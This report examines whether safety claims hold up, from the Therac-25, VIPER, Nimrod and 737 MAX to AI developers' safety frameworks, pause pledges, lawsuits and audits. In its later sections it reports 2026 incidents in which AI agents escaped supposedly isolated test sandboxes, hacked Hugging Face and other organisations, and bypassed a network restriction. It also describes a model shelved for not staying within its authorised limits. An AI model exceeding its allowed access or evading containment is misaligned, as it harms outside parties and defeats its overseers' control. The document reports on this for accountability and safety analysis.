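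A hospital in Yakima, Washington, had this improved version when a patient developed a strange striped burn in December 1985. The staff wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused it. Their physicist later explained that they had ruled out a malfunction because of the promised improvement. AECL's number had led them to dismiss good evidence of an overdose.

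In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed the settings as verified, and she started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which no manual at the hospital explained, and displayed a dose lower than the one prescribed. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did when the machine paused. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident.

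An AECL engineer reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the company suggested an electrical fault. The hospital had an engineering firm look for one, but the firm found nothing, and the hospital started using the machine again. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and another man received a fatal overdose.

Setting the machine's magnets took about eight seconds, and because of a programming error, the software detected changes on the screen only at the start of that period. If the operator corrected the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. No part of the program compared the two. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out with the operator how to reproduce the fault.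 AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them to type faster.

The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and shut down whenever a new class of students began to practise on it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist there discovered that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries were triggering the fault, and that the protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-20's clean record was thus evidence about the software and the interlocks together, and it no longer applied when AECL reused some of the software without all the interlocks.

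Hospitals could hardly check what AECL told them, because the company refused to let users see the source code. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had required only a notification that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

In January 1987 an unrelated fault caused a second overdose at Yakima. The program skipped its check of the turntable on every 256th pass through one routine, and the operator happened to give a command at that moment. AECL then agreed to add an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator had asked for one that November, before four of the six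 overdoses.

Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote afterwards that nobody could be certain of having found every software problem, but that he was confident the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. The new circuits protected patients from faults that nobody had yet found, which AECL's bug fixes could not do. But Leveson and Turner warn against blaming one cause. AECL also had no procedure for following up reports of injuries, and an interlock would not have fixed that.

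### A microprocessor sold as proved

AECL claimed a good record for its software, whereas the makers of the VIPER microprocessor claimed to have proved its design correct. Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed VIPER in the 1980s for uses such as aircraft, reactor control and medical instruments. Makers of ordinary chips rely on testing, which can never be complete. Checking a chip's addition of every pair of 32-bit numbers would take nearly 600 years at a billion additions per second, and addition is only one instruction. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, VIPER's developers wanted to specify the chip's behaviour mathematically and prove formally that the detailed design met the specification.

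Viper's designers described the chip at several levels, from the instructions a programmer uses down to individual logic gates. A complete proof would have to show that each level agrees with the next. Cohn's *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* gave a machine-checked proof for the top two levels. American reviewers working for NASA later found that nobody had completed the proof down to the gates.

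MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, described VIPER as the first commercially available microprocessor with a claim that its design had been proved correct, and traced the controversy to a disagreement about what "proof" means. To a logician, it means a chain of steps that a machine can check from beginning to end. Many engineers would also accept a careful argument on paper, backed by simulations of the parts it doesn't cover. The claim was defensible in the engineers' sense, but a buyer could easily have understood it in the logician's.

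Charter Technologies, a British firm that had taken a licence for VIPER and sold development tools for it, sued the Ministry of Defence for misrepresenting the chip. A judge might have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof, but the case never reached that point. *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof* (MacKenzie, 2006) lists in its references an e-mail of 5 June 1991 titled "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn".

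The VIPER dispute didn't follow an accident, and a gap in a proof does not mean the chip had a dangerous fault. VIPER may well have been more reliable than its competitors. But "proved correct" in a brochure is itself an attestation, so the buyer must ask who is making it and what it covers. The same applies when a developer calls a test environment isolated. A later section describes AI agents that left such environments.

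Specialists could check the VIPER claim because Cohn had published exactly which levels her proof connected. Most microprocessor buyers couldn't follow such a proof, but they could have asked for a list of the levels and the kind of evidence for each. A vendor can do better by supplying the proof as a file, which the buyer can run through a proof checker that the vendor did not write. The buyer then has to trust the checker and understand the specification, which is still a lot to ask but much less than trusting the vendor's sales material. A system builder could also avoid depending on the claim by adding a second, simpler safety channel that doesn't use the chip.

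### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped after the aircraft refuelled in flight and ignited on a hot-air pipe.

On paper, the Nimrod was well assured. *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's (2009) report to the British government on the accident, recounts that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case, and that the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Consultancy fees exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

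Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, calling the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors and missed the most important dangers, and he thought a careful one would have prevented the accident. Those who prepared it widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the task as paperwork.

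Even if the fleet had never changed, 30 years without such a fire would support, at 95% confidence, only a claim of less than one fire in ten years. But engineers had modified the Nimrod several times, including for refuelling in flight, and the early years provided no evidence about hazards that the later modifications introduced.

According to the press report *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, BAE's managers rushed the work and cut corners. In 2004 the company gave ministry officials and QinetiQ a misleading impression of how it had assessed the hot-air pipes. It had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ was in a position to notice, but it endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Each of the three organisations could assume that another had looked for the danger.

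The obvious design remedy was to keep hot pipes away from places where fuel could collect, or to do without them. After the accident the RAF stopped using the hot-air system in flight, and later it also stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air. These restrictions made the aircraft less useful, a drawback that Kletz's safer designs sometimes share.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them risk cases. He agreed with Lord Cullen, who had led an inquiry into a rail crash, that they should be "an aid to thinking about risk". *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, by the consultancy Risktec, lists his six principles. Among other things, a risk case should be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", so that the people responsible for an aircraft do the thinking themselves. It is less clear how an outsider could tell such a case from a bad one that is well written. One partial test is whether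 the exercise ever led anyone to change the aircraft.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose higher when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle at which air met the aircraft, but MCAS acted on only one of them. On both flights that crashed, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise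 it.

Boeing's safety argument assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise the problem within about four seconds and switch off the motor that moves the tail, as they would for a familiar fault. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and he considered the outcome catastrophic. Ordinary crews were even less likely to respond in time because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as little different from the previous model, because it had promised to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

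The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, could have checked these assumptions, but it delegates much of the certification work to the manufacturer's own employees, who examine designs on the FAA's behalf. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the delegates who answered reported undue pressure. The auditors in Gujarat were more independent in that they worked for separate firms. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth version of the 737, so the FAA issued an amended certificate and did not examine the whole aircraft as a new design.

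The committee's staff published their final account that September as *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They rejected the idea of "a singular failure", in a passage quoted by Levin (2020) in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. They blamed Boeing's engineers and managers as well as the FAA, and found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the regulator, its customers and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff worked for the Democratic majority, which is a reason for care with their judgements about motives but matters less for the facts about MCAS.

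Boeing already had a better design in its KC-46 military tanker, whose version of MCAS uses two sensors. The Therac-20 likewise had protection that its successor lacked. Before the MAX flew passengers again, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Pilots still have to respond correctly to some failures, but an error in one sensor can no longer cause this failure.

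Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law still lets manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but it gives the agency a say in which employees do so and makes interfering with their work punishable. It also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. An expert panel set up by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities to retaliate against these employees, because managers could still influence their pay.

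### What four failures can and cannot establish

All four cases are well known because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often safety claims are false. Suppose 600 of 1,000 aircraft have safety cases that are paperwork exercises, and six of the ten aircraft that crash are among those 600. The 600 would then be no more likely to crash than the other 400, even though investigators would find a bad safety case behind each of the six crashes and might reasonably blame it. Haddon-Cave examined one lost aircraft and had no comparable study of aircraft that flew safely. The case of Infineon's certified chips also lacks a comparison with certified chips that did not fail.

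Hindsight makes a memo about a slow test pilot look like an obvious warning after two crashes, but engineers on a large project write thousands of memos, and most of the worries in them never materialize. Leveson and Turner say they had to infer much about how AECL developed its software, because the company's internal practices never became public.

Case reports are better at showing how a failure can happen. A single overdose refutes the claim that overdoses are impossible. The Therac accidents also come close to a controlled comparison, because the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a software fault but only the Therac-20 had the full set of interlocks. The fault blew fuses on the Therac-20 and killed people on the Therac-25. The interlocks' effect is hard to explain away, although the machines differed in other ways and hospitals did not have to report injuries.

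The other cases have no such comparison. They are consistent with the view that attestation fails when the person vouching depends on the manufacturer for money or information. But that dependence alone is not enough to make a product dangerous, because the people who vouch for airliners also depend on the manufacturers, and airliners rarely crash.

### Why delegated certification has worked for airliners

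The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and it has little choice. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that doing the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff. Yet airlines' safety record is excellent. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US airline had a passenger airliner accident that killed more than one person. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to about 1 in 14 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes.

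Much of the improvement came from construction. Jet engines became more reliable, and airliners gained devices that warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Training also improved. Aviation is a well-known success, so choosing it as an example has the same drawback as choosing famous accidents. Still, the industry had to learn which devices it needed, and it has three institutions for learning this that were weak or missing in the other cases.

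People in aviation report incidents even when nobody is hurt. In the United States, flight crews can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs, so they don't have to admit a mistake directly to the regulator that licenses them. At the time of the Therac-25 accidents, by contrast, only manufacturers and importers had to report injuries from medical devices. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA heard of less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in hospitals. Hospitals learned of one another's accidents mainly through personal contacts. Someone who had also read about the Hamilton accident would have recognized the significance of the Chicago fuses sooner.

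The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents independently. It does not certify aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA without criticising its own decisions, and it publishes its findings. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. AECL, the manufacturer, largely investigated itself and blamed a faulty switch. The UK Ministry of Defence owned the Nimrod, approved its safety case and decided whether it could fly. It set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after Haddon-Cave's review.

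Aviation regulators can ground an entire type of aircraft. The FDA did not have AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25 until February 1987, 20 months after the first overdose.

All three institutions were in place for the MAX, but they worked too slowly. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS had misfired on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew regain control, but the crew's written report left out much of what had happened, and the airline flew the aircraft again the next morning. After the crash, the FAA sent pilots instructions and let the MAX keep flying, although its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, a day after the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

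These institutions therefore limit how long people believe a manufacturer's false claim, but they do not prevent the manufacturer from making it. Aviation is well suited to this because crashes are hard to miss, recorders preserve evidence of what happened, and each lesson applies to thousands of nearly identical aircraft. An unnoticed leak of customer records has none of these advantages. Even in aviation, the correction came only after 346 deaths, so a regulator that learns from accidents needs some other protection against those that are unacceptable even once.

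## How AI developers' safety statements have held up

Outsiders rarely see what happens when an AI developer tests a model or decides to release it, so they depend mostly on documents the developer writes. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes what the model can do, how they tested it and which safeguards they use. Many also have a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first safety framework in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

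### What could show a statement to be false

Measured test results are the easiest statements in these documents to refute. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a test of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, and the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anyone with the same model, proposals and human answers could repeat the test and check the figure.

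An accurate figure can still mislead. In a November 2026 paper that Kumari describes, Anthropic warned against relying on how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a high score, though someone in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help. A model may also refuse at first but comply after several follow-up questions, which single-question tests can't detect.

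Descriptions of safeguards are harder to check from outside. Anthropic says in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it will maintain a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous questions and answers. A user who gets a dangerous answer past the classifiers has shown that they are imperfect, but not that Anthropic described them falsely. To show that, someone would have to find a model running without them, and hardly anyone outside the company can check.

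Nobody can check a commitment about future conduct on the day a developer makes it. In the same policy, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models. After six months, anyone can see whether a report has appeared. But a developer can change a commitment before it falls due.

A judgement that risk is low is the hardest kind of safety statement to refute. Anthropic (2026) stated on its policy updates page in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning roughly that it could not fully replace a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic added that ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In a post introducing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now passed most of the quick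 tests for biological weapons risk, so it could no longer argue strongly that this risk was low, but that the tests did not show it to be high either.

Events may not show whether a developer's estimate of risk was sound. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, that estimate may have been reasonable even if the catastrophe happens, and far too low even if it doesn't.

### Twelve frameworks graded as texts

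*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examined what 12 developers' frameworks commit them to. The SaferAI researchers compared the texts with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers first scored the frameworks, two others reviewed the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

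Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard on purpose, so low scores were to be expected in a young industry. But a developer that copied the best provision any competitor had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this.)

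Assurance processes were the weakest of the measures for treating risks in the review, with a median score of 6%. Stelling and colleagues use the term only for ways of showing that a model is safe from loss of control, in which it acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%. It listed properties that its safeguards should secure, for example that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously, but gave no measurable thresholds for them. Other developers mostly described ongoing research or did not address assurance processes.

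A likely reason is that nobody yet knows how to do this well. Amazon could fill nearly three pages with its security measures, down to the encryption standards, because engineers have decades of experience with encryption. There is no comparable engineering for a model's trained behaviour. Developers scored even lower on some other criteria, for less obvious reasons. For example, none scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already thought of.

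The frameworks also contain few numerical claims that a test could disprove. For instance, no developer had specified that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its safeguards may succeed. Such a claim would take little work to check. By the formula for clean tests, 299 failed attempts in a row would support it with 95% confidence, at least for attempts like those the testers made.

Stelling and colleagues graded only what developers wrote, so a careful developer that writes little scores lower than one that writes detailed promises and ignores them. As an example of a broken promise, they note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework said it would share evaluation results. The review also checked only whether a commitment was present, so a developer could earn credit for a danger threshold set too high to be useful.

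The ranking depends on this choice. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence besides frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic's top score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

### Attempts to grade conduct

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring whether companies keep their word. They scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the White House in 2023, using what the companies had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%. Companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements, so some of that low score may reflect a lack of disclosure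 rather than weak security.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index grades safety practice in general and doesn't count kept and broken promises, but it reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to specified dangers.

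Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, whose customers can add their own safety controls. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy.

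According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether developers follow their safety frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard audit exists. Watchdogs have done much of the checking by reading the developers' documents closely, since outsiders have had little else to compare.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category, and the Midas Project said the model was released without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded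 that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about what OpenAI had promised. This kind of disagreement is a problem for the law too. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project has since made a complaint under the same law against xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, over missing transparency information for a later Grok model.

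Developers sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It considered the safety risk minimal in each case. An outsider would have had great difficulty discovering that the techniques were missing. Their omission could matter more than the delay, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's abilities will make the model look safer than it is.

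### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Under the "if-then" commitments in Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Many people took this as an unconditional promise.

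Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had exceptions from the start, and they became broader. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, of October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite, points out that Anthropic could also revise the policy at any time. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company could not back out of its commitments.

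On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. It now lists what it will do regardless of competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list includes much of what it had promised to do on its own, such as security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. It also introduced the Risk Reports, which outsiders will review in some circumstances, and a public list of safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

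Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give other companies and governments a clear signal to act on, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Even an extensive laboratory trial on biological risks did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it was finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

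Williams and Freund also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict promise about what to do after a bad test result can thus make the reported results less reliable.

Critics mainly reply that the pledge was useful because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Williams and Freund think that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They say a pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that reporting that the risk is too high while defending the release will have much less effect. If the problem is that no company can realistically act alone, they add, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that such changes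 have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, is less surprised and thinks the company is giving up a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

Williams and Freund came round to a more favourable view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. This is a persuasive defence of the new policy, but hardly of the old one. If observers who had studied the pledge closely did not expect Anthropic to keep it, the people who relied on it had less assurance than they thought. A promise is credible when breaking it would do the company more harm than keeping it, and Anthropic could withdraw this one with a blog post and some loss of trust.

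In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. No conduct could contradict that statement. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the idea of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute notes that neither company has defined what would start or end such a pause.

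### Test environments that were not isolated

In 2026, several claims by AI developers that test environments were isolated turned out to be false. Developers test dangerous abilities in these environments, called sandboxes, which are supposed to have no contact with real systems. Isolation is a built-in limit, so one would expect a developer to know whether a sandbox has it.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it assumed could not reach outside systems. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

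METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had therefore been wrong about the agents' contact with each other as well as with the outside world.

On 30 July, Anthropic similarly disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The faulty tests went back to April, so the earliest went undisclosed for at least three months. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September, so the July count was either incomplete or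 soon out of date.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the developers knew their descriptions were false, so heavier penalties for lying would not have helped. A test message sent by someone other than the developer, however, might have revealed a forgotten connection. Passing such a test means less when the program inside the sandbox is good at hacking, because it may find a route that nobody thought to try. The assumptions used for a customer-service agent's sandbox may therefore not be enough for one that holds an expert attacker.

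### When developers did stop

The incidents led both companies to pause some training, a step that Anthropic had stopped promising in February. OpenAI paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models meant for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

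On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

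OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

It is unclear how far these decisions kept a specific promise. Stelling and colleagues found a commitment in OpenAI's framework to "halt further development" at its critical danger thresholds, so the pauses have some basis in the text. But most of the pauses followed an incident. The shelved model is closer to what a framework is for, because a bad test result stopped it before it reached the public.

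Withholding a finished product is also better evidence for an outsider than pausing training. It costs the company sales, and anyone can see that the product is not on the market. A pause in training is costly too, but outsiders can't see whether the computers have stopped, so they depend mainly on the developer to tell them that a pause has begun, how much it covers and when it ends. However, one cancelled release doesn't show that OpenAI would cancel the next if a competitor were about to overtake it.

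### States sue over safety claims

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separate complaints in their own courts but share the same lawyers, and that long passages of the complaints are identical. No court has yet tested the allegations.

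The states' central charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They say OpenAI created a false impression of safety, partly through an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research and through the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The complaints also mention the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

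Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also seek damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. One proposed order would restrict the development of models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values. No developer can currently demonstrate that, so the order would in effect ban their development.

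OpenAI answered the states' lawsuit by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and some of the allegations may concern incidents before then, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The states reply that new safeguards do not show that the chatbot is now safe enough.

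The eight suits were still open in mid-November, and other states had also sued. Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Oregon sued the company for $2 billion on 17 November, accusing it of lying to parents, according to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*. The amount is 2,000 times the largest fine California can impose for one violation of a safety framework. Florida had sued in June, and a federal judge sent its case back to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

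California's own suit, filed on 16 November, deals most directly with the isolation failures. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. His office says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

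American courts often treat vague praise of a product as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, so a claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" may be hard to prove false. A claim of constant oversight is more specific, and a court can order the company to hand over records for checking it that no customer or watchdog could obtain. OpenAI has already published some of the evidence. Because the October complaints cite its admissions about the Hugging Face attack, other developers may have a reason to publish less about their own incidents.

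## Outside audits of AI developers and the laws that call for them

An AI developer's public documents leave out much of what an outsider would need to check them. Some of the omissions are reasonable, since security details would help thieves and training details would help competitors. An auditor can study such material in confidence and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do with a company's accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how this could work for "frontier" developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best in the world. Auditors would verify the developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against the law, industry standards and the developers' own policies.

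Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations might gain from a larger market for audits. These authors also know from experience which information auditors find hard to get.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine its internal workings, and grey-box access lies in between.

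| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and written statements by the company | The auditors' own tests for dangerous abilities, limited attacks on the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Possible already |
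| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box use of key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests, longer attacks, checking that the audited model is the one in use, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Automatic monitoring of models and computing use, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
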